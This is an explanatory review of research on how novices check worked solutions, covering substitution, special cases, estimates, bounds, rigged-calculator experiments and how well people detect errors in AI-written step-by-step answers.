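Substituting values back makes novices better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more suspicious, because a right answer passes however doubtful the reader feels. False alarms come mainly from slips in the reader's own arithmetic. Suppose a novice uses substitution to check 100 solutions, ten of which have wrong answers, and makes a slip in one check out of 20. About 4.5 of the 90 solutions with right answers will seem to fail, as many as the unaided reader flagged in the example at the start. But nearly all ten wrong answers will also fail,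 whereas the unaided reader caught four. Repeating the arithmetic after a failure would remove most of the false alarms.

Readers can still repeat the author's mistake when checking the answer. Someone who believes the 3 multiplies only the x could work out 3(22/3 + 5) as 22 + 5 and get 27. Adding the numbers inside the bracket first avoids this because it leaves no bracket to multiply out.

### Back into the problem, not the equation

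Checking the answer to a word problem fully requires substituting it into the original problem, not just the equation. Suppose a shirt costs $60 after a 25% price cut, and the problem asks for the original price. A flawed solution sets up the equation x − 0.25(60) = 60 and gets x = 75, which satisfies the equation but not the problem, since 25% off $75 is $56.25.

Substituting 75 into that equation gives 75 − 15 = 60, which is correct. But in the story, a 25% discount on $75 would be $18.75, making the sale price $56.25, not $60. The original price was $80. The author took 25% of the sale price instead of the original price, and substituting into the equation can't reveal this because the equation contains the same mistake.

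The simplest way to avoid the trap is to cover up the solution and work through the original problem using the answer. If the answer is that a shirt originally cost $75, the checker takes 25% off and compares the result with the sale price in the problem. This is usually easier than solving the problem, because the checker works forwards from the original price instead of backwards from the sale price.

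The same method exposes the flawed answer to the tank problem. In 2.5 hours the pump adds 1,800 litres to the 1,800 already there, which leaves the 5,400-litre tank a third empty.

Putting the answer back into the story does not help a reader who shares the author's misunderstanding. Someone who thinks "25% off" means 25% of the sale price will take $15 off $75, get $60, and accept the answer because $15 is 25% of $60.

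### What a passing answer can hide

An incomplete answer can pass when substituted back, because substitution tests only the values that were found. For example, dividing both sides of x² = 5x by x gives x = 5. This value passes, since both sides equal 25, but the division has lost the other solution, x = 0.

Students and AI systems can also reach a correct answer by an invalid method. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but digits do not cancel that way. The answer would pass a substitution check, and the reader might then use the same method on another fraction.

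Sometimes the problem does not give enough information to determine an answer. In *Sensemaking of physics equations*, Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known experiment in which researchers asked primary-school children the age of a captain whose boat carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Most of the children combined the two numbers. An age of 36 fits the story, but so does 35 or 50. If very different answers fit equally well, the solution relies on an assumption that the problem does not state.

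The minimum problem is harder to check by substitution because its supposed answer, 4√2 (about 5.66), is not a value of x or y. The reader can still try values of x and y that add up to 1. With x = 0.4 and y = 0.6, the expression is about 5.83, and it rises to 5.86 at x = 0.45 and 5.93 at x = 0.35. A few trials can't prove that the expression never equals 5.66, but they give the reader good reason to doubt the answer.

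### Testing the method on an easy case

A special-case check tests a method or formula on values for which the reader already knows the right result. Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4. Crossing out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but 12 is half of 24, so the method is wrong.

The shirt solution fails a similar test. If $60 were half the original price, almost anyone could say that the shirt used to cost $120, but the flawed method would set up x − 0.5(60) = 60 and get $90.

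A proof has no final answer to substitute back, but readers can still test its general claims on special cases. In the flawed proof about primes, a reader who tried 5, 9 and 13 would find that the claim about remainder 1 fails at 9. A single counterexample like this refutes a general claim, although no number of successful cases can prove one.

Substituting a value is a useful check only if the reader knows independently what the result should be. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a formula for an object's acceleration down a slope. At 90 degrees the slope is vertical, so the formula should give the acceleration of free fall. At 27 degrees, the reader has no known value to compare the result with.

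Beginners often choose values for which the result is hard to predict without the formula. In one set of interviews, first-year students checked a formula involving two masses by substituting specific numbers such as 2 kg and 5 kg, while third-year students made one mass 100 times the other. When one mass is so much larger, it is often possible to predict roughly what will happen without the formula.

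A wrong formula can also pass several special cases. When two weights hang from a string over a pulley, they accelerate at g(m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂), where g is the acceleration of a falling object and m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Suppose a solution gives g(m₁ − m₂)/m₁ instead. This is correctly zero when the masses are equal, because the weights balance, and correctly g when there is no second weight, because the first falls freely. Of the three cases, only removing the first weight exposes the error, because the formula then divides by zero when the second weight should fall freely.

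### Shrinking a counting problem

Counting problems often have very large answers and no equation to substitute them into. One example is finding how many eight-letter passwords, made only of capital letters, contain at least three Es. A tempting but incorrect solution chooses three of the eight positions for the Es, which gives 56 possibilities, and then fills each of the other five positions with any of the 26 letters, for a total of 56 × 26⁵, or 665,357,056.

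Every password produced this way contains at least three Es, so a reader who explains each step may find nothing wrong. A rough check of the size would not help either, because the incorrect total and the correct one, 575,111,451, are both tiny compared with the roughly 209 billion possible passwords.

A smaller version makes the error obvious. Suppose the passwords have three letters, the only letters are A and E, and there must be at least one E. The same method chooses a position for the E in three ways and fills the other two positions in four ways, giving 12 passwords. But only eight strings of any kind exist:

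AAA, AAE, AEA, EAA, AEE, EAE, EEA, EEE

Seven of them contain an E. The list also shows that the method counts EEE three times, once for each E it might have placed first, and every string with two Es twice. In the full problem, it overcounts passwords with more than three Es in the same way.

Readers have to be careful about how they shrink the problem. If they keep the requirement of three Es but allow only three letters, the method gives one password, EEE, which is correct. The error doesn't show because there is no room for a fourth E.

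In interviews about this and four other counting problems, 22 university students got 42 of 103 initial answers right. All had taken a course in discrete mathematics, and ten were graduate students, so they were better prepared than most novices. They used smaller cases only 15 times. Six of the ten graduate students and four of the 12 undergraduates tried the strategy at least once.

The strategy usually helped those who used it. The interviewer later showed students a second answer to some of the problems, and they had to decide which of the two plausible answers was wrong. One student applied both password methods to four-letter passwords with at least three Es and got 104 and 101. The difference was small enough to trace, and he found that the tempting method had counted EEEE more than once. However, he already knew that the answers disagreed, which a reader with only one solution would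 not know.

Another student checked a small case, and the result seemed to confirm her mistake. Her formula gave six ways to place two identical letters in three positions, and she listed six three-letter words with exactly two As. But the words also differed in their remaining letter, and there were only three ways to place the As. She began to sort this out when she listed four-letter words.

In Eizenberg and Zaslavsky's (2004) study of how undergraduates verify solutions to counting problems, only 43 of 108 initial solutions were correct, a similarly low success rate. One way to verify a solution was to apply the same method to smaller numbers, which a mathematician did effectively and some students tried. Eizenberg and Zaslavsky thought this strategy might come naturally to students but would need direct, systematic teaching to be used correctly, because it is easy to accidentally change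 a problem's structure while making it smaller.

### Checking the units

In a unit check, the solver tests whether the two sides of an equation measure the same kind of quantity. If a solution to the tank problem multiplied 3,600 litres by 12 litres per minute, the result would be in square litres per minute, which can't be a time. Dividing the litres by the rate gives an answer in minutes.

Checking units is one of the easiest checks to learn because the reader needs to know the units but very little about the situation. Hofmann and colleagues conclude from earlier research that students learn it fairly early and reliably, and that their main difficulty is remembering which units belong to which quantity. The 31 physicists they surveyed at one university thought it was much easier for students than checking how a formula behaves at extreme values.

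*Using math in physics* (2020) reports that students struggle with unit checks and tend to resist learning them, partly because they expect answers to be numbers and don't see how units will help them get one. Physics courses also rarely ask students to check units as a separate task, so some of the difficulty may come from lack of practice.

The main weakness of a unit check is that many wrong answers pass it. Correct units are necessary, but as Hofmann and colleagues point out, they don't show that a formula is right. The time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is 2π√(l/g), where l is its length. Replacing 2π with 3 or 50 would leave the units unchanged. The shirt solution also passes, since every amount in it is in dollars.

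### Do novices make these checks?

Students rarely use special cases on their own, and a written suggestion may not change that. Lenz, Emigh and Gire (2018), in *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, interviewed eleven introductory physics students. Six were in a course that prompted them to reflect on their homework answers and specifically suggested checking special cases. None of the eleven checked a special case during the interview or knew the strategy.

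The interviewers had even designed one of the tasks to encourage the strategy. Lenz and Gire report in *Students' lack of awareness surrounding special-case analysis* that nine of the students did not remember the strategy when asked about it later, and two thought it sounded familiar. At least some of the six evidently remembered little of the homework suggestion.

More advanced students may know how to check their answers and still not do it. None of the students interviewed for *A cross-context look at upper-division student difficulties with integration* (2019) spontaneously reflected on their final expression. When prompted, students at this level could generally check units and whether a quantity went to zero far away. They had more trouble showing how it went to zero, such as whether doubling the distance would halve it.

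Asking students to check an expression does not necessarily tell them how to do it. In *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions*, Thompson and Akinyemi collected 214 written responses to such a request. Most introductory students proposed deriving the expression again or comparing it with another source, such as a classmate or an authority. Deriving it again can work for students who are able to, but it loses the main advantage of validity checks, which is that they don't require solving the problem.

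Students asked to work out a special case may still not use it to check their answer. *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics* (2019) describes homework in which some questions asked students to examine particular cases and others asked them only to make sense of their answers. Few students went on to judge whether their answer was correct. In *Student Application of Special-Case Analysis for Physics Sense-Making*, Hahn, Emigh and colleagues found that students sometimes justified the result of a special case by appealing to their "correct mathematics", although the purpose of the check is to find out whether the mathematics is correct.

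A prompt for novices should therefore ask for the comparison as well as the calculation. In the shirt problem, "Try the method on a half-price shirt" leaves the comparison to the reader. A safer prompt would be "What did a $60 half-price shirt cost before, and does the method give that price?"

### Prompting compared with teaching

Teaching has better results than prompting, although most studies of it measure how students check their own work. In *Impact of teaching students to use evaluation strategies*, Warren (2010) tested activities that taught physics students when, why and how to check units and special cases. He reports that these activities can greatly improve students' understanding of both strategies, and that this has a significant effect on how well they solve problems. An earlier talk, *Evaluation as a Means for Learning Physics* (Warren, 2005), described a comparison of two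 large introductory courses to investigate such activities. Understanding a check and solving problems are both different from catching errors in someone else's solution, but a reader who understands the check has at least the main skill required.

McDonnell and Mullally (2016), in *Teaching Students How to Check Their Work While Solving Problems in Genetics*, come closer to separating the effect of a lesson from that of a prompt. Their second-year students had to propose how a trait was inherited. They could check the proposal by asking whether it would produce the data in the question, which is much like substituting an answer back into the original problem.

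On a first quiz, students were asked to show how they decided whether their answer was correct, and 35% showed some form of checking. In a 45-minute lesson, the instructor then solved a problem aloud and demonstrated how to check it. On a second quiz two days later, 98% showed checking. The second quiz's prompt was more explicit about checking and the course now gave marks for it, so the increase can't be attributed to the lesson alone.

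After a term of practice, 40 of 64 students (63%) still showed their checking on an exam question that neither asked for it nor gave marks for it.

In the second quiz, 40 of the 57 students who checked a wrong or incomplete first answer then proposed a different one, but only 11 of these new answers were clearly better. Students could often tell that something was wrong without knowing how to fix it. That is a serious limitation in an exam, but less so for someone deciding whether to trust a worked solution. Almost no first answers were fully correct, so the quiz does not show how often checking would make students abandon a correct answer.

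How thoroughly students checked mattered more than whether they checked at all. On the exam question, the 26 students who compared their answer with only some of the information given averaged 3.8 points out of 6, about the same as the 24 who showed no checking (3.6). The 14 who compared it with all the information averaged 5.7. This may be because stronger students check more thoroughly, but a partial check can also miss an error. For example, a reader who confirmed only that the pump delivers 1,800 litres in 2.5 hours would not discover that the tank was still a third empty.

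There is less evidence that teaching helps students use smaller cases. *Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) reports a study of seven college students. Some of those who received training later used smaller cases successfully, but the group was too small to show how well the training would work for others.

Regular practice with wrong solutions may also help. Paulovics, Csapodi and Nagy (2026), in *Error analysis in teaching combinatorics*, surveyed 26 trainee teachers who had spent a semester deciding whether counting solutions attributed to Winnie-the-Pooh were correct. Sixteen agreed that the exercise had directly helped them solve such problems correctly more often. One wrote that it had become easier to recognise their own and other people's wrong solutions. The survey recorded students' opinions and did not measure how many errors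 they could find.

*Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (2018) offers a more hopeful view of prompting. Its exploratory analysis of interviews suggests that students already have many of the necessary ways of thinking, and that small interventions can sometimes get them to use these. This seems most plausible for substitution, since anyone who can work out a sale price can check the $75 shirt once they know to start from the original price. It is less plausible for special cases, which Lenz and colleagues' students did not recognise even after seeing them suggested in their homework.

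Teaching special cases and units could particularly help readers who can't follow the steps in an AI's solution. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, recommend teaching both after 12 of their 20 trainee physics teachers had trouble following the mathematics in an AI's answer for the electric field near a charged rod. Someone who can't do the integral could still check that the field far from the rod resembles that of a point charge, but only if they have learned that it should.

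## Do estimates and reasonableness checks catch wrong answers?

An estimate check usually takes less arithmetic than substituting the exact answer back into the problem. The reader works out a rough figure or range and compares the answer with it. A plausibility check may take no arithmetic, since the reader only judges whether the answer could be true. For example, a reader can tell without subtracting that a woman born in 1942 was not 114 years old in 1994.

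People often fail to make these checks, even though both look easy. When a rigged calculator gave 114 as the answer to that subtraction, about four in ten of the college students using it showed no suspicion.

### A calculator with built-in errors

That result comes from three studies with a total of 482 undergraduates, reported in *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019). The students thought they were helping to test a tutoring program. They solved a short series of problems with an on-screen calculator and took a 28-question test of numeracy (the ability to understand and use numbers).

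In the first study, half of the 240 students had a normal calculator, and the other half had one that added 15% to the results of two problems. It gave 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 − 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they retyped the calculation or entered the right answer instead of the one on the screen.

Among the students who used the rigged calculator, 20 of 94 showed suspicion on the subtraction and 8 of 109 on the division. In a feedback box at the end, only four of the 120 students reported any suspicion. The box did not mention the calculator, so others may have noticed something but not thought it worth reporting.

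Students with the normal calculator almost never retyped a calculation (2% on the subtraction and none on the division), so the suspicion in the other group was mostly a response to the wrong answers rather than a habit of double-checking.

LaCour and colleagues distinguish two ways of noticing a wrong answer on a calculator. People can check deliberately, for example by estimating the answer before they calculate, or something about the answer can catch their attention when they had no plan to check. The researchers call the point at which an answer catches someone's attention that person's "passive threshold", and they designed their studies to find out what triggers it. Because nobody asked the students to estimate, the low detection rates show how seldom people notice errors in passing, but are only weak evidence of how many they would catch if they estimated every time.

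The researchers made the calculator take four seconds to show each answer for half the students, hoping the delay would encourage some estimating. The delay gave students time to estimate without prompting them to, and it made no significant difference.

### Larger errors and real-life wording

For the second study, with 120 students, LaCour and colleagues raised the error to 120%, the only level that had substantially increased suspicion in small pilot tests. They also added two problems where the calculator's answer broke a basic rule, giving −63 for −9 × −7 and 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9. For the third study, they repeated the second with 122 students and offered a $5 gift card to each of 12 students drawn from the top 15% of performers.

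| Calculation | Correct answer | Shown in study 1 | Suspicious | Shown in studies 2 and 3 | Suspicious, study 2 | Suspicious, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | – | – | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
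| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | – | – | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

(The percentages are of students who used the calculator on that problem. The paper prints 52% and 38% for the first two figures in study 3, which do not match its own counts.)

Many more students reported suspicion at the end (47 of 120 in the second study and 54 of 122 in the third), but most still accepted a division result that was more than double the right one. Students were no more suspicious of answers that broke a rule about signs or size than of answers that were only much too large.

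The wording of a problem could affect whether students suspected an error. Half the students saw bare calculations, while the others saw the subtraction as a question about a grandmother's age and the division as a question about the cost of one credit hour (a unit of college teaching). In the second study, the odds of suspicion were about eight times as high with the real-life wording (converted from the paper's estimate). Wording made no significant difference in the first study, where the errors were small.

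Comparing the studies suggests that large errors raised suspicion mainly when the problem was about something familiar. For bare calculations, increasing the error from 15% to 120% did not significantly increase suspicion. The first study took place at a different university from the other two, so the comparison across studies is weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study.

Students with higher numeracy were more likely to become suspicious in all three studies, but no less likely to use the calculator in the first place. The reward did not increase suspicion, although students in the third study scored higher on the numeracy test (an average of 16.6, compared with 14.4 in the other two). The chance of a $5 gift card may have been too small an incentive, or trying harder may not help people who aren't looking for errors.

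### Estimates and bounds

The division problem shows how the size of an error limits what an estimate can catch. One easy way to estimate 6,766 ÷ 12 is to round 6,766 to 7,200, which is divisible by 12 and gives 600. The calculator's 648 is 8% above this estimate, and the correct answer is 6% below it. Readers will therefore accept both answers if they allow a 10% difference from the estimate, and reject both if they allow only 5%.

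A pair of bounds separates them. Since 6,766 lies between 6,000 and 7,200, the answer must lie between 6,000 ÷ 12 = 500 and 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600, which rules out 648. The upper bound uses the same calculation as the estimate, but the reader also remembers that 7,200 was too high, so 600 must be too high as well.

| Answer shown for 6,766 ÷ 12 | Compared with the estimate of 600 | Between 500 and 600? |
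|---|---|---|
| 563.83 (correct) | 6% lower | Yes |
| 648 (15% too high) | 8% higher | No |
| 1,240 (120% too high) | 107% higher | No |
| 5,638.3 (misplaced decimal point) | more than nine times as large | No |
| 536.83 (two digits swapped) | 11% lower | Yes |

The answer with swapped digits falls within the bounds, so they don't expose the error. A reader who accepts anything within 10% of the estimate would only just catch it, and one who allows 15% would not. Narrower bounds would also expose it, since 6,600 ÷ 12 is 550, but the reader would need a reason to choose 6,600.

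Misplaced decimal points are among the easiest errors to catch. The Open University gives students the example of 3.421 + 5.986 + 12.00987, which is roughly 3 + 6 + 12 = 21. A calculator result of 3,438.99587 is obviously wrong, and comes from leaving out the first decimal point. But someone who typed 3.241 instead of 3.421 would get 21.23687, which fits the estimate as well as the correct answer, 21.41687.

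Even without a formal estimate, people find it easier to reject an answer that is further from the correct one. In *Brain-mechanistic responses to varying difficulty levels of approximate solutions to arithmetic problems*, people judging approximate answers became faster and more accurate as the gap between the options grew from small to medium, but a large gap made them only slightly faster still and no more accurate.

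Correct bounds never exclude a correct answer, but they are easy to get wrong. Craghead (1991), in *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation*, describes the usual method for multiplication, which is to round both numbers down for the lower bound and up for the upper bound. This puts 465 × 87 between 400 × 80 = 32,000 and 500 × 90 = 45,000.

The same method fails for division, because dividing by a larger number gives a smaller answer. For 474,257 ÷ 8,127, rounding both numbers down gives 400,000 ÷ 8,000 = 50, and rounding both up gives 500,000 ÷ 9,000, or about 56. The correct answer is 58.4, so a novice using these bounds would reject it. The lower bound should be 400,000 ÷ 9,000, about 44, and the upper bound should be 500,000 ÷ 8,000, about 63.

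Sometimes a rule bounds the answer without any rounding. *Implicit Learning of Arithmetic Regularities Is Facilitated by Proximal Contrast* gives the example of 225 ÷ 15 = 345, which a reader can dismiss because dividing by 15 can't make 225 larger. Similarly, 0.5 × 0.9 can't be 3.45 because it is half of 0.9. The last digit can also expose an error. Since 4 − 2 is 2, the answer to 1,994 − 1,942 must end in 2, which rules out 60 even though 60 is not far from a rough estimate of 50.

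A reader who has a rule wrong will reject correct answers. LaCour and colleagues also asked students to simplify −5.25². By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, but just seven of the 120 students in the second study got it right. Most thought the two minus signs would cancel. They would have thought a calculator that correctly showed −27.5625 had the sign wrong.

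### Knowledge of the world

Estimating an answer and judging whether it is realistic require different knowledge. To estimate a grandmother's age from 1994 − 1942, a reader has to know that subtraction is the right operation and be able to round the numbers. To reject an age of 114, they only need to know roughly how long people live. But that knowledge won't help them reject 60, which is an ordinary age for a grandmother even though the correct answer is 52.

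The tuition problem is harder to check this way, which may help explain why fewer students became suspicious of it. Someone who doesn't know what a credit hour costs has no reason to find $648 stranger than $564. Even $1,240 might seem plausible, unless the reader notices that six credit hours at that price would cost more than the bill for 12.

A numerical estimate usually follows the same plan as the solution, so it can't reveal that the plan is wrong. In the tank problem from the section on checklists, the flawed solution divides 1,800 litres by 12 litres a minute and gets 2.5 hours. Rounding those numbers would give about the same answer. A bound based on the situation would expose the error. Filling the whole 5,400-litre tank would take 7.5 hours. Two-thirds of it still needs filling, so the job must take more than half that time, which rules out 2.5 hours.

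Some errors pass every estimate and reasonableness check. The flawed answer to the shirt problem was $75, and the correct one was $80. Both are believable prices a bit above the $60 sale price, so a reader needs an exact check to tell which is right.

When readers lack the relevant knowledge, someone else can supply it. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) added short sentences that put a number in perspective, using ratios, ranks or changes of unit. For example, a budget cut of a billion dollars comes to about $3 for every person in the United States. In three randomised experiments with more than 3,200 people, such sentences substantially improved readers' ability to detect measurements that the researchers had altered. The comparison has to come from a reliable source, because one based on the same wrong figure would make that figure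 look more reasonable.

Readers without such help can also see errors that aren't there. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman describes an experiment with 300 people, several of whom struggled to recognise mathematical errors in news stories. Readers who thought they had noticed an error rated the story and its source lower, whether or not the story contained one.

### Do people estimate, and how well?

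People seldom estimate unless asked. LaCour and colleagues cite a 1982 study of sixth-graders by De Corte and Somers as evidence that students almost never estimate the answer before calculating. They also cite two later studies by Pugalee as evidence that students tend not to evaluate their answers afterwards.

Students who are asked for an estimate don't always make one independently of the exact calculation. Craghead cites several studies in which students calculated the exact answer and then rounded it to look like an estimate. That defeats the purpose of the check, because any mistake in the calculation will also be in the estimate.

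Many people also find estimating difficult. In a national assessment of American 13-year-olds that Craghead reports, only 24% chose the best estimate of 12/13 + 7/8 from a list. Each fraction is close to 1, so the sum is close to 2. In *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, Hanson and Hogan (2000) tested 77 students under time pressure. The students did well at adding and subtracting whole numbers but poorly at multiplying and dividing decimals and subtracting fractions. They were better at calculating answers than at estimating them, so for some readers an estimate may be less reliable than repeating the calculation.

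Cortés Flores, Backhoff Escudero and Organista Sandoval, in *Analysis of Strategies of Mathematical Estimation Among Secondary Students*, interviewed the 12 best estimators out of 248 Mexican students, most of them about 13 years old. All 12 could estimate the sum of five large numbers and the area of a rectangle, but only a quarter could pick out the reasonable answer from several fraction sums. Of the ten questions, only that one asked them to judge answers instead of producing them, and judging is what a reader of a worked solution has to do. The question also involved fractions, though, which may have been the source of the difficulty instead. The students said they estimated outside school but were neither taught nor asked to do so in school.

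### Trusting the machine over the estimate

A reader who makes a good estimate may still abandon it when a calculator disagrees. Craghead describes a 1980 study by Reys, Bestgen and colleagues, who rigged a calculator to give wrong answers and asked good estimators to check their estimates with it. The estimators usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong. Later researchers, including Glasgow and Reys in 1998, used rigged calculators to see how far highly numerate people would defer to them.

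A calculator will give a wrong answer if someone types the wrong number, even though it is sensible to trust its arithmetic over a rough estimate. *Unreliable numbers* reports laboratory findings that people enter about 3.5% of numbers wrongly without noticing. If these slips are independent, about seven in every 100 two-number calculations will contain at least one.

Suppose that a reader's estimates disagree with all seven of those wrong answers, and that the estimates are badly off one time in ten. They will also disagree with about nine of the 93 right answers, so seven of the 16 disagreements, or 44%, will come from a typing error. Even someone who trusts calculators completely therefore has good reason to retype the numbers when an estimate disagrees. Retyping wouldn't have helped the students in these experiments, because their calculator repeated its errors every time.

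People defer to AI systems in much the same way, though incentives have had more effect there. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI hardly ever declined to answer. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the advice less and answered more accurately.

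The gift-card draw in the calculator study had no such effect, perhaps because it did not penalise errors. Marcoccia and colleagues measured participants' answers, not error detection, and the participants may have become more wary of the AI in general. An experiment testing whether the penalty helped people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones would also have to include questions the AI answered correctly.

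### Estimating before seeing the answer

One way to make people estimate is to hide the answer until they have done so. UC San Diego describes a calculator called QAMA that shows a result only after the user has entered a reasonable estimate, and Berry and Malcolm (2012) presented a similar app for schools. Such a device could expose typing errors. Someone who means to divide 6,766 by 12 but types 1.2 will estimate about 600, and the calculator should refuse this because it expects something near 5,638. But neither description reports whether users catch more errors. No experiment seems to have required an estimate before showing an answer and then measured how many right and wrong answers people rejected. (Committing to a full answer first, which the section on rereading covers, is a more demanding task.)

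The closest evidence comes from a study of apartment pricing. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a simple statistical model's price predictions. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who saw this prediction priced the apartment higher than people who had no model. Those who could see the model's formula corrected the error less than those who saw only its prediction.

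In a third experiment, about 1,000 people priced all the apartments before they knew there was a model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that pricing an apartment first may have helped people notice its odd layout before the details of the formula distracted them. But the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the order of the apartments, so this doesn't prove that estimating first helped. In a fourth experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and seeing the formula no longer made people noticeably worse at correcting the errors, which supports the idea that the formula had distracted them.

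Auditors check a company's accounts by working out what a balance should be and comparing it with the reported figure, but seeing that figure first can influence what they expect. *How Does an Initial Expectation Bias Influence Auditors' Application and Performance* (Pike, Curtis and Chui, 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors who had seen the reported balance favoured explanations and evidence suggesting that it was reasonable. If trained auditors are open to this influence, novices probably are too, so they would do better to write down an estimate before they look at the answer.

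## Which of these checks can ordinary users apply to an AI's step-by-step answer?

Most of the solutions in the experiments so far came from people, or from experimenters who altered a correct text. An AI's answer can contain the same mistakes, but with fewer visible signs of them. A student who is unsure of a step may leave a gap or cross something out, while a language model usually writes a false step as fluently as a correct one, so readers can't rely on awkward writing to find errors.

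Errors on routine questions have also become rare. In a UK classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors flagged factual errors in five of the 3,617 messages that an AI maths tutor drafted, about 0.1%. Short tutoring messages leave less room for error than full solutions do. The rate was higher in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), where two coders found at least one error in 167 of 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a statistics mock exam (7%). Most of the feedback with errors (137 pieces) was on answers that students had got wrong.

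When errors are this rare, most objections will be mistaken. The unaided reader in the example at the start flags 40% of flawed solutions and 5% of sound ones. Across the 3,617 tutoring messages, this reader would catch two of the five errors and object to about 181 sound messages.

### Right answers with wrong steps

An AI can also reach the right answer through a false step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 step-by-step solutions that three AI models wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. With help from physicists and other AI models, they marked each final answer right or wrong and looked for the first false step. The final answer was right in 154 solutions, but 24 of those contained a false step.

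Most of these 24 errors did little damage. Eight were in reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were false side remarks, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips that did not affect the requested result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the model correctly answered that fitting a mute to a violin lowers a resonance frequency, but it argued from a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity.

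Someone who only needs the number can tolerate most of these errors. They matter more to a student who will reuse the method. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but crossing out matching digits gives the wrong answer for most other fractions.

A reader with an answer key can see immediately that a final answer is wrong. Yeadon and colleagues tested whether the key also helps to find the false step, using eight AI models as judges rather than people. Each model judged the solutions first without the right answer and then with it. The key raised the share of wrong-answer solutions flagged by 30 percentage points. On the 24 solutions that had a right answer but a false step, there was no sign of a gain (a change of −8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +3).

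The key helped less with locating errors. The judges named the exact first false step in 26% of the flawed solutions without the key and 38% with it. With the key, they less often missed the error entirely, but more often pointed to a step after the first false one. They may have worked backwards from the wrong answer, although the experiment doesn't establish this. People also find this task hard. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step.

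### What users check and what they object to

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked AI answers at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. A quarter mentioned comparing the answer with other sources, usually through a search engine. This works well for a fact or a standard formula, but users won't find a calculation with their own numbers online.

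Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this fails when the only errors are hard to spot. Likewise, most students in the calculator experiments never became suspicious of a division result that was 15% too high. Some respondents had stopped checking as they came to trust the AI, and others thought checking defeated the purpose of using it.

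When students object to an AI's output, it is seldom because they think it is incorrect. *Beyond Correctness* (Shakiba and Chaffey, 2026) analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students recorded 962 exchanges with AI tools. The students rated 82% of the outputs as perfect and reported 172 interventions, such as editing the output or changing their request. A perceived error prompted 29 of these interventions (16.9%), or 3% of all exchanges. In 128 (74.4%), the output did not fit the task, for example because it was too generic or went beyond the project's scope.

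Nobody independently judged whether the outputs were correct, so the low figure could mean there were few errors or that the students missed many. The course also centred on design rather than programming, which makes questions of fit more prominent. Students had to describe an intervention only if they rated the output as flawed, which gave them a small reason to call it perfect.

### How well people find the flaws

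In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) strongly encouraged participants to look for flaws in an AI's work. They showed eight AI analyses of a TV company's sales data to ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science. The AI had written and run code for each analysis, but participants saw only a plain-language account of the methods and results. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in basic pay.

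Virk and Liu give no overall detection rate, but participants caught no flaw consistently. Many flaws were noticed by only one person, and some that could have led to bad decisions were missed by everyone. One task was to find how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot several of the flaws they missed. Most didn't notice that an analysis of sales peaks ignored the time of year. In another task, the AI looked for the highest sales the company could get by changing things like advertising, but only within the range it had tried before. Nobody objected, though spending more than before is an obvious option. Participants were generally better at noticing faulty logic than what the AI had left out.

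The experiment had no group without the warning or the bonus, so it can't show what either contributed. Every analysis had at least one flaw, so the experiment also couldn't measure how often participants would wrongly flag a flawless one. At least one participant objected to something sound, asking that more data be used to test a statistical model than to build it.

People do better on simpler material. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates each judge ten AI-written solutions to grade-school word problems. Nine of the solutions contained a planted error. Students who read ordinary step-by-step text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and located the false step 66.1% of the time.

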